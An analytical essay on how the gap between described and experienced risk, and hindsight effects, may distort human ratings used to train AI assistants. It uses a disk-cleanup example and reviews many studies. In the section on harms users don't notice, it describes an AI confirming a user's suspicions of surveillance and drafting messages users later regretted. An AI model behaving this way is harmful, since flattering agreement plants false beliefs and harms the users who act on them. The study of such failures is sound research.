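Cubitt and colleagues designed their card experiment to test several such explanations one at a time. Two groups turned over the same 40 cards, but only one group knew that these were the whole deck. Another group also knew this but had to choose from memory, without a record of the cards on the screen. Neither uncertainty about the deck nor reliance on memory made a significant difference alone. However, with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

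Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig (2010) likewise conclude that memory limits play only a small part, but they think the format of the information may matter. To look at format more closely, Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, had students either read the odds of a gamble or draw samples that matched those odds exactly, then asked how likely the prize was. Students who had sampled were more accurate when they answered with a frequency, such as 2 times in 10, than with a percentage. Those who had read the odds were more accurate with a percentage for medium and large probabilities, and nearly perfect either way for small ones. This is decent evidence that people represent described and sampled odds differently in their minds, but it doesn't show that the difference changes what they choose.

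### The weight of a stated probability

For readers, the standard account is prospect theory's weighting function. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a possible loss with a stated probability p receives the weight

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

The parameter δ (delta) sets how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If δ is 1, they are equal. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a δ of 0.69 for losses. For a loss with a 1% probability, 0.01^0.69 is 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum, 1.0348, raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.0508. The weight is 0.0417/1.0508, or about 0.04, so the loss counts as though its probability were about 4%.

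| Stated probability of the loss | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 25.7% |
| 50% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 94.5% |

On a graph, the weights form a backwards S, steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Raising the risk from 0 to 1% adds four points of weight, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.6 points. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, describe two common interpretations. The flat middle suggests a limit on thinking, because people don't seem to discriminate well between moderate probabilities. A 50% chance of winning usually gets a weight below 50%, which suggests a pessimistic attitude.

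Under the formula, the 1% risk of losing 500 hours in the disk question feels like an average loss of 20 hours instead of five. A reader who weights the risk this way still chooses correctly at 1%, because Answer B is better anyway. But Answer A becomes the better choice once the risk falls below one in 500, and the same reader, if they counted the hours at face value, would keep rejecting it until the stated risk fell to about one in 8,000.

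That last figure extends the formula further than its inventors would have liked. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that "highly unlikely events are either neglected or overweighted", and they repeated the point in 1992. The formula can't account for neglect, because it gives every stated risk above zero a definite weight, and that weight is always too large when the risk is very small.

The shape of the curve can also create a gap between responses to described and experienced probabilities, even when everyone weighs probabilities in the same way. Aydogan and Gao imagine a group of people who each draw five times from a gamble with a 10% event. Half see the event once, a frequency of 20%, and half never see it. If they all use the loss curve above, they give the event weights of 25.7% and zero, which average 12.9%. Someone who uses the same curve but is told that the probability is 10%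 gives the event a weight of 17.0%. As a group, the samplers therefore look less sensitive to the rare event than the person who was told its probability.

### Naming an outcome

A description gives people a number, but it also tells them that an outcome exists, and that alone may increase the outcome's influence. Erev, Glozman and Hertwig (2008) call this the mere-presentation effect in *What impacts the impact of rare events*.

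They tested it with 109 students at the Technion, who sampled from two buttons as in the 2004 experiment. One group saw blank buttons, while the other saw buttons labeled with their possible outcomes but no probabilities, so a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 4 points was labeled "4 or 0". Both groups drew about the same number of times. The labels reduced the share of students choosing this gamble over a certain 3 points from 72% to 40%. The share fell from 69% to 54% when the prize was 4.5 points, and from 48% to 34% when it was 3.5.

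Part of this is probably ordinary learning. People who have never drawn a zero learn from the label "4 or 0" that zeros exist, and they can infer from a button labeled only "3" that 3 is certain. Erev and colleagues acknowledge that the labels added information but don't consider this a flaw, since people often know what could happen without knowing how likely it is. A sentence in Answer A warning that the command "may delete project folders" would give a reader the same kind of information.

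The value people place on a gamble also depends on what they compare it with. In another experiment, Erev and colleagues had students learn the odds by drawing coloured cards, then told them what each colour would pay and asked them to choose between the gamble and a series of certain amounts. One gamble offered a 10% chance of winning 32 points, worth 3.2 on average. The median student valued it at 7.5 points when the certain amounts ran from 0 to 32, but at 1.4 when they ran from 0 to 4. The first group appeared to overweight the rare prize and the second to underweight it, and the same pattern appeared in all seven gambles in the experiment. A 10% chance of losing 32 points seemed as bad as a certain loss of 6 points in one condition and 2.6 in the other.

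Much of the weight people appear to give described risks depends on what else is on the screen, so it is hard to claim that they overweight those risks by a fixed amount.

### A gap without rare events

The explanations so far concern rare events, but description and experience can also lead to different choices when no outcome is rare. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) used gambles with two equally likely outcomes. Students at the University of Alberta chose between coloured doors on a screen. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave either 0 or 40. Two more doors worked the same way with losses. The same students also chose between written versions of these options, with a pie chart showing the even odds.

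In the first experiment, 56 students (after exclusions) saw the result each time they opened a door. When they read about the options, they mostly played safe with gains and gambled with losses, the usual pattern in research on described risks. When they learned about the options from the doors, they did the opposite. Sampling error can't account for this, because the better outcome of the risky doors came up 51.6% of the time for gains and 50.3% for losses.

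Immediate wins and losses might have made the students more excited, so Ludvig and Spetch ran a second experiment with 27 new students. This group learned about the doors in a training period and then made all their choices, written and experienced, without seeing any results. They still gambled more on gains and less on losses in the experienced choices than in the written ones. Ludvig and Spetch suggest that people may value the amounts themselves differently when they have experienced them.

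That explanation is tentative, since the points were worth no money and the samples were small.

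## Does the gap carry over to people who rate AI answers?

Someone rating Answer A, the quick command from the disk question, usually doesn't read the odds of a bad outcome or sample any outcomes, unlike participants in the gamble experiments. The description-experience gap therefore doesn't directly explain how people make ordinary ratings, but it suggests what might happen if developers gave raters more information.

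No published study seems to have tested whether the gap carries over to people who rate AI answers. A direct test would show people the same answer with a known risk left unmentioned, stated, or experienced through sampled outcomes, and compare their labels. For now, we have only predictions from the gamble research and a few experiments on related tasks.

### Predictions for four cases

Hertwig and Wulff point out that people may have a description of a risk, experience of it, both or neither. Their distinction gives four predictions for the disk question.

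| What the rater has to go on | Predicted error | Likely labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Misses the risk | A, however high the risk is |
| A stated probability | Gives the risk too much weight | B, correctly at 1%, but also when the risk is small enough to be worth taking |
| A sample of outcomes | Usually sees too few losses | Mostly A (82% of people who see 20 runs see no loss) |
| Both | Unclear, because the two errors pull in opposite directions | Unclear |

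The most common case is probably a risk that the answer doesn't mention, which the gamble experiments cover least. The closest parallel is a person who samples a few times, never sees the loss and doesn't know it exists. But a rater who thinks of the danger may overestimate it. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) cites a survey in which teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when it was really 0.04%. In another, Americans thought a smoker had a 38% chance of developing lung cancer, when the true figure was between 6% and 13%. Some raters of Answer A might therefore treat the risk as zero while others greatly overestimate it, with few estimates near 1%.

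If answer A includes a warning that the command "may delete project folders" but no probability, we should expect fewer votes for A, since Erev and colleagues found that merely naming a bad outcome made people avoid a gamble. Whether A would then get too few votes depends on the true risk.

Going by the weights in the previous section, raters who overweight a stated risk will choose the wrong label only if the risk is between about one in 8,000 and one in 500.

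The hardest case to predict is a system administrator who reads a warning of a 1% chance of loss but has run the command 50 times without trouble. At that rate, 61% of people who ran it 50 times would have had no trouble either. The warning may make the loss seem more likely than it is, while the administrator's own experience makes it seem impossible.

### Rating on someone else's behalf

Participants in the gamble experiments chose for themselves, with their own small winnings at stake, whereas a paid annotator chooses for a stranger and loses nothing if the stranger's folder disappears. Hertwig and Wulff list as an open question how far watching other people's outcomes works like experiencing them oneself. Camilleri and Newell's experiment gives some reason to expect a difference, because people clearly chose as if they underweighted rare events only when each draw cost or earned them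 money.

Raters may also apply a different standard when they think they are teaching a machine. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a norm to a system that would learn from them. Someone who would run the quick command on their own computer might still vote for B because they think an assistant shouldn't recommend that command. That would make labels more cautious than the rater's own choices, but nobody seems to have measured this for rare risks.

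### Estimating a risk and acting on it

Rating also differs from choosing in a way that could reverse the predicted error. Barron and Yechiam had 24 students at the Technion choose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 15% chance of losing 20, which have the same expected value. The students saw both results after every choice, and the 20-point loss came up in exactly 15 of the 100 rounds, so every student saw a representative sample. In the second half, they also estimated the chance of a 20-point loss in the next round.

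Their average estimate was 27%, well above the roughly 16% they had seen up to that point. At 27%, the risky button would lose 5.4 points on average, so by their own estimates they should have avoided it, but they pressed it in 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of a loss and mostly took the risk. When the rare event was a prize instead, all 20 participants overestimated the chance of winning but mostly declined to try for it.

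A preference label looks like a choice, while a safety score looks more like an estimate. If raters behave like these students, the same rater could choose an answer as the one they prefer and then give it a bad safety score.

Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) proposed a less paradoxical explanation, though, in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*. They replicated the result in three experiments with 412 participants and concluded that most people were looking for patterns. After a loss, participants thought another was unlikely for a few rounds, then increasingly thought one was due. They took the risk whenever they didn't expect a loss, which was most of the time. Their estimates rose and fell in the same way, and because estimates could go much further above 15% than below it, this raised the average. For 83% of participants, a higher estimate went with fewer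 risky choices, so their beliefs and choices were roughly consistent.

On that account, the contradiction depends on making the same choice repeatedly, which raters of separate answers don't do. Another of Szollosi and colleagues' results is encouraging for rating. A group that only watched the outcomes and was paid according to how accurately it estimated the risk gave the estimates closest to 15%. But this group had 120 outcomes to learn from, and the design doesn't show how much of its accuracy came from not choosing and how much from the larger reward for accuracy. Still, a developer would probably learn more about whether raters have noticed a risk by asking them to estimate it than by inferring it from their preferences.

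### What raters expect to happen next

Even a rater who sees only the text can imagine what will happen to the user. Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents have studied a similar problem, in which raters compare short clips of behaviour that often end before the outcome is clear. To learn from these comparisons, the researchers have to assume something about how people judge the clips.

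Under the usual model, called partial return, people prefer the clip that earns more reward while it lasts. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose an alternative based on regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because that car has lost no points so far. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the second, as most people presumably would.

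Both models give each clip a score S and use Bradley and Terry's formula to turn the difference between two scores into a probability. In the partial-return model, S is the sum of the rewards in the clip. In the regret model, S is minus the total regret, and the regret of each step is

V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

V*(s) is the reward an agent could expect from situation s onwards if it made the best possible decisions. Q*(s, a) is the reward it could expect if it first took action a, the one shown in the clip, and then made the best possible decisions.

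Suppose one hour is worth one point and a clip of Answer A ends as soon as the disk has free space. A has earned one point and B none, so the partial-return model predicts that 73% of people prefer A. B is the best decision because its expected value is 0 and A's is −4. A's regret is 4 and B's is 0, so the regret model predicts that only 2% prefer A.

But the 2% applies only if raters know about the folder. A rater who doesn't know about it would see A as the best decision and B as a waste of an hour. A then has a regret of 0 and B a regret of 1, so the regret model also predicts 73%. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise good decisions, and that this will be less true where raters lack expertise.

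They tested the two models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who watched a delivery van move around a grid where it earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model fitted better, with an average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. It gave the choices people made a probability of roughly 57%, against 54% and 50%. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that people consider more than what happens in the clip. The experiment provides little evidence about rare risks, because the van's moves involved no chance and participants had learned the rules by playing.

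The wording of the question may affect which standard people use. In the same delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some people which path had "better immediate outcomes" and others which reflected "better decision-making". The first question moved labels slightly but significantly towards partial return, while the second had no clear effect. They also tried a version in which tunnels sent the van to random places. Neither of their reworded questions had a significant effect of the intended kind there, but with about ten people per group, they could easily have missed one. Teaching people to calculate regret or partial return worked much better than rewording the question.

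Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two models largely coincide for a chatbot that gives a single answer, so choosing between them wouldn't change how developers train it. But the rater's expectations still affect the label, and could matter more for AI agents that take many steps. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues argue that someone judging an unfinished chain of reasoning imagines how it will continue, and may reverse their preference if they imagine it going badly. Their regret-based training method improved results on mathematics and preference benchmarks, but this is only indirect evidence about what raters imagine.

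### An experiment on raters' beliefs

The nearest thing to a direct test is in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that people judge an action by what they think the agent will do next, rather than by what a perfect agent would do. For example, the shortest route for a car that sometimes swerves might run along a cliff. Raters who wrongly assume the car drives perfectly will prefer that route, and training on their labels may produce a car that goes over the edge.

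To test whether such beliefs affect labels, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Every clip showed legal driving without accidents, but in each pair one car drove faster, in a way that could be dangerous if it made a mistake, and the other drove more cautiously.

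After attention checks and balancing the groups, 46 people remained in each. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The difference was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crashes would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The control group didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

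These participants, like a reader of Answer A, had to judge a risk that wasn't visible in what they were rating. Their labels depended on whether they had seen the car fail or succeed beforehand. It is therefore plausible that raters who have lost files to a bad command will judge Answer A differently from those who have only seen such commands work. But the clips had no known accident rate, so the experiment can't show whether anyone gave the risk too much or too little weight. The researchers also excluded 113 of the 259 participants in the checks and used only answers given with the highest confidence.

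They used simulations to study how raters' mistaken beliefs affect training. Artificial raters labelled routes across a grid with a cliff, and the agent sometimes moved at random. Agents that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 on average when the raters knew this and −8.5 when the raters assumed flawless movement. Excessive caution also lowered scores. Flawless agents scored 7.9 when the raters knew they were flawless, but only between 1.7 and 3.5 when the raters expected errors. Accurate beliefs didn't always give the best result, however, since agents with a 10% error rate did better when the raters assumed there were no errors.

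Dandekar and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, misjudging one action's value by δ means the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. In a one-step problem like the disk question, γ can be zero, so the limit is δ. A rater who thinks A gains an hour when it loses four is wrong by five hours, and a model trained to follow that rater would give A instead of B and lose four hours per use.

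### From label shares to a reward

Suppose one rater in five notices the danger to the folder and votes for B, while the other four vote for A. Fitting the reward model to these labels means finding the lead m, A's score minus B's, that minimises

−0.8 ln(P) − 0.2 ln(1 − P), where P = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

The minimum is at P = 0.8, so m = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. The reward model scores the worse answer 1.39 points higher than the better one.

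| Raters who notice the risk | Raters who prefer A | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | −1.39 |

If every rater who notices the risk votes for B and everyone else votes for A, B scores higher only when more than half of the raters notice the risk.

Collecting more labels doesn't help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the standard assumption that disagreement is noise around a fixed preference, so enough labels will reveal that preference. A's lead of 1.39 has a standard error of 0.25 with 100 labels and 0.025 with 10,000, so the developers would become ten times more certain of a wrong ranking. Majority voting makes the problem worse. If five raters judge each pair and developers keep only the majority label, A wins 94% of the time and its lead doubles to 2.79.

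Removing unreliable raters might not help either, because a rater who never thinks of the folder will vote for A every time and would pass any test of consistency. Removing raters can still change the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

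Training can then make a model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Developers usually reward the model for high scores but penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. A formula like the one Kim and colleagues derive gives the best trade-off between the two. For a single answer, it multiplies the model's original odds of giving A over B by exp(m/α), where α is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave each answer half the time and α is 1, the trained model gives A 80% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. If α is 0.5, the odds are 16 to 1 and the model gives A 94% of the time. If α is 0.1, the odds are about a million to one.

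### Why the minority's concern disappears

The lead of 1.39 would be the same if the command destroyed 50,000 hours of work instead of 500, as long as one rater in five still noticed, because each rater who notices can cast only one vote for B, however alarmed they are.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but isn't available to the reward model, which would include whether a rater noticed the folder. When there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. With two answers, this is majority rule. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students.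 Training on users' preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the few who need it.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range would suggest that raters disagree about Answer A, and developers could then penalise answers with a serious chance of a low score.

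Preference labels do contain some information about strength. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, larger differences in quality tend to produce more lopsided votes, and a reward model can also learn from similar pairs. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. The votes are equally lopsided although the stakes are very different. In the disk question, the votes even favor the worse answer, because the hour saved is easier to see than the folder lost. Most preference data sets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so developers wouldn't see the 80–20 split.

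Whitfill and Slocum instead asked raters how much they would pay to get the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five raters, who reported that each took only 6–10% longer than an ordinary preference. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain preferences. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, since only the first model had been trained to predict amounts.

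Recording the strength of preferences would help with the disk question, but not enough. Suppose raters report the value of A over B in hours. The four who miss the risk each report a gain of one hour, and the one who notices it and judges it correctly reports a loss of four. The average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, a tie, although B is better by four hours. If the rater who notices the 1% risk gives it a weight of 4%, as prospect theory predicts for a stated probability, they report a loss of 19 hours and the average becomes −3. B then wins, but only because one rater overweights the risk that the other four miss.

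## Do people rate an AI answer differently once they know what came of it?

Someone who votes for Answer A, the quick command, would presumably change their mind if it deleted their project folder. The studies below suggest that people revise their ratings after using an answer, and that they lower them more often than they raise them. But people can lower a rating for harm only if they notice the harm and connect it with the answer. Most of the outcomes in these studies were also everyday, such as a disappointing recipe.

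### Ratings two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested BITE, a browser extension that collects two ratings of the same AI conversation. When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, a pop-up asks them to rate the conversation on several five-point scales. The extension then compares the emails they open in Gmail with their conversations. If an email is on the same topic as a conversation and shares enough words with it, a second pop-up shows the conversation again and asks whether they would now rate it differently. A hotel booking confirmation, for example, might prompt a second rating of travel advice.

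Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and the participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| What participants rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | Above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | Above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
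| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

On each of the five scales, most people who changed their minds became more critical. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and its p-value was just under 0.05, which is weak evidence when five scales are tested.

The researchers presumably compared one average per person, which would explain why 29 falls in clarity and no rises could still be due to chance. If they had treated the ratings as independent, the p-value would have been far below 0.001. (A common version of their test gives exactly 0.068 when four people's averages all fall.) Averaging by person would be the right method, because a few people can supply most of the ratings, but it means the study has at most eight data points per scale, rather than 71.

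It is also unclear how many of the second ratings were made with hindsight. A matching email doesn't show that the person had followed the advice, let alone how it turned out, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues call it a proxy. About 69% of the captured conversations were about homework, and an email may reveal little about whether a homework answer was right.

The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful, but needed YouTube to understand it and was disappointed by the meal, although that conversation wasn't among the 71. Both learned something about the answer by using it, but people also changed their minds for other reasons. The participant who tried the recipe became warier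 of the AI's habit of agreeing because the repeated surveys drew attention to it, which is an effect of the study itself. Another participant raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several research papers on the topic.

The study had no control group that rated a conversation again after two days without any related event, so some of the drop might have appeared anyway, particularly if the first ratings were close to five and had little room to rise.

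Even a much better version of this study would probably reveal little about rare harms. If each of the 71 conversations had carried a 1% risk of disaster, there would have been a 49% chance (0.99^71) that none ended in disaster.

### Harms that users don't notice

In a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a Claude model to check for three kinds of risk: that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and messages. In one pattern they describe, the AI confirmed a user's suspicions of being watched and followed, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof.

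Users gave all three kinds of conversation a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Most of these users may have clicked before anything came of the advice, so these ratings alone are weak evidence about hindsight. The researchers also looked for signs in the text that harm had already happened. Ratings were still above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values or taken on moral judgements that weren't really theirs.

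The classifier identified these harmful actions largely from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent messages the AI drafted. People who say they regret following advice can be expected to rate it badly, so their ratings don't show that users in general rate bad advice lower once they have acted on it. Someone who sent such a message, damaged a friendship and never mentioned it to Claude wouldn't have been counted.

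The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. Many of these people had already acted on their beliefs, for instance by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and some had lost money or faced legal trouble. Most still believed what they had been told, so from their point of view the AI had helped them discover the truth. If asked again a month later, they would probably give another thumbs-up. Somebody would have to check the belief itself to correct such a rating, because living with the consequences doesn't show the user the mistake.

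Similarly, a user who asked the disk question and then lost a folder may blame a failing drive or their own carelessness, and never take back the thumbs-up they gave Answer A. The passage of time is therefore not enough to turn an immediate rating into a hindsight rating.

Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different answer, and each rating covered a whole conversation. They report that the pattern held in every subject area they checked, so it is not just a result of people giving more thumbs-up in conversations about relationships than in those about software. Harm of this kind appears to be rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low,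 because people may not realise what has happened or may not return to the conversation to say so.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to a trained assistant. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into such behaviour, generated 32 answers to each, and had a reward model of the kind used to train assistants choose among them. Its choices contained about as many problematic answers as a random selection would. This is better than the thumbs data might suggest, but the reward model still didn't steer away from those answers. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the result doesn't show what would happen if developers trained directly on thumbs-up clicks.

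### Judging code by running it

When an AI's answer is computer code, people can run it and see the result right away. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a website where users ask for a program, receive versions from two unnamed AI models and can run both before voting. They can click through the resulting web page or game, and edit the code to see what changes. Over five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations, and the researchers analysed 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had been run.

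Zhuo and colleagues argue that people can't judge code reliably without running it. In their example, two models write code for a photo gallery. Both versions look reasonable to someone reading the code, but when users run them, only one produces an attractive, working gallery. They also cite older research in which people who had only read code often misjudged whether it was correct.

The researchers didn't ask people to vote on the same programs from the text alone, so the human votes can't show how much difference running the code made. They made that comparison only with AI judges. They gave 15 models the same pairs of answers, with and without the results of running the code, and measured how often each model agreed with the human vote. Thirteen agreed more often when they had the results. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. One model's fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The gains were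 often largest for code that draws diagrams, where Claude Sonnet 4 went from 55.0% to 71.8%.

Running the code therefore seems to reveal things that the human voters cared about and that a model had trouble working out from the text. People would probably have trouble too, but the experiment doesn't show that. It also measured agreement with human votes rather than correctness, so a judge that marked down an attractive web page for a security flaw the voters had overlooked would have scored worse.

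A program that draws the wrong diagram usually does so every time, so one run exposes it. Answer A's command fails on only one machine in a hundred, so a single test would probably miss the problem. The site also runs each program in a temporary sandbox, an isolated environment with no project folder to lose. Anyone who tested Answer A there would see the free space appear and would trust the command more than someone who had only read it.

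### Ratings compared with measured results

We can also check whether people's ratings agree with an independent measure of how well they did. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 programmers had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the others had help from one of several models, through either a chat window or suggestions that appeared as they typed. Hidden tests determined whether each solution worked. Afterwards, the programmers who had used AI rated its helpfulness out of ten.

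| Model | Time per task compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 5.1 |

Programmers rated CodeLlama-34b as less helpful than the smaller CodeLlama model, even though those who used it finished tasks faster. In the chat version, they were about 23% faster (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%). Many complained that the larger model's autocomplete suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat answers took about ten seconds to arrive instead of five. These problems were easier to notice than the time saved.

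These models are now old, most of the participants were students, and each group that used AI had only about 25 to 35 people. The difference in accepted suggestions between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance, and none of the models significantly changed the number of tasks people completed. Still, the result raises a problem for hindsight ratings in general, because a person can know what happened without knowing whether the answer helped. These programmers had seen whether their code passed the tests before they rated the AI, but each had worked with only one model, so they couldn't know how long the same tasks would have taken with another model or with none.

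Mozannar and colleagues checked whether the suggestions programmers accepted were still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Programmers kept suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the differences in speed. So for the larger CodeLlama model, whether programmers kept the code was a better guide to the model's value than their ratings were.

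*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial of personal advice, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions during their conversations.

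People who had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. These ratings are weak evidence that the advice helped. The difference was the same in the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, and after two to three weeks that group's well-being was similar to that of people who had discussed a personal problem.

The control group also shows how easily people could blame an answer unfairly. In every condition, including the chats about hobbies such as gardening or football, about 6–8% of participants had got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety by the follow-up. Someone who followed career advice and then became depressed might well give that advice a low rating in hindsight, even though people who talked about hobbies got worse about as often.

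Measuring too early would also have been misleading. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, but this difference had gone by the follow-up. Immediate reactions are therefore not always too favourable, even though BITE's participants became more critical with time.

### Would the ratings have changed anyway?

People often rate the same text differently even when nothing has happened between ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two collections of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, for repeated or very similar items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they were that far apart in 36% of cases. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help,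 at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Inconsistency like this could easily explain why BITE's participants changed so many ratings. It explains less well why 32 trust ratings fell and only eight rose, since random changes should go up about as often as down unless the first ratings were already near the top of the scale. A control group would have settled whether inconsistency was the cause, but BITE didn't have one.

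The PluriHarms ratings also roughly indicate how often people misjudge serious danger from text alone. In 392 comparisons, the researchers had judged one of two similar requests to be more harmful. In 7.9% of these, the participant rated the request judged less harmful more than 15 points higher than the other. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing, so at least one of those ratings must be badly wrong. But this method misses anyone who underestimates both requests, and participants rated users' requests rather than an AI's answers.

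Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters were more lenient. Those above the median for inconsistency gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than those below it. Careless reading may make people miss danger, but the gap could also come from random answers. A person who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who picks numbers at random will average about 50, so random answers will look lenient if most of the requests are harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

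The rater's condition at the time may also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that stress or distressing work could change what a person rewards, and that this could affect many raters at once if they work under the same conditions. These shifts cancel out over many labels if they are random, but not if most of the labels come from people in the same poor state.

Suppose rested raters notice the danger in Answer A 40% of the time and tired raters 10% of the time. If tired raters supply two-thirds of the labels, 20% of all labels come from someone who noticed. By the formula from the previous section, the reward model then scores A 1.39 points above B, compared with 0.41 if all the raters were rested.

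This is still a hypothesis, though there is a plan to test it, and most of the public evidence on strain among annotators concerns people who moderate harmful content, not people who compare answers. It still matters for any study that collects ratings at two different times, because a person interrupted while reading email may be in a more critical mood than the same person at the end of a pleasant chat, whether or not the advice worked.

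The third difficulty is that people choose whether to give feedback. Suppose 10,000 people use Answer A and 100 of them lose a folder. If 5% of the other 9,900 click thumbs-up, there are 495 thumbs-up. If half of those who lost a folder come back and click thumbs-down, 9% of the feedback is negative, though only 1% of users were harmed. If only one of the 100 realises that the command was to blame and comes back, the figure is 0.2%. A developer who sees only the clicks can't tell whether they overstate or understate the harm.

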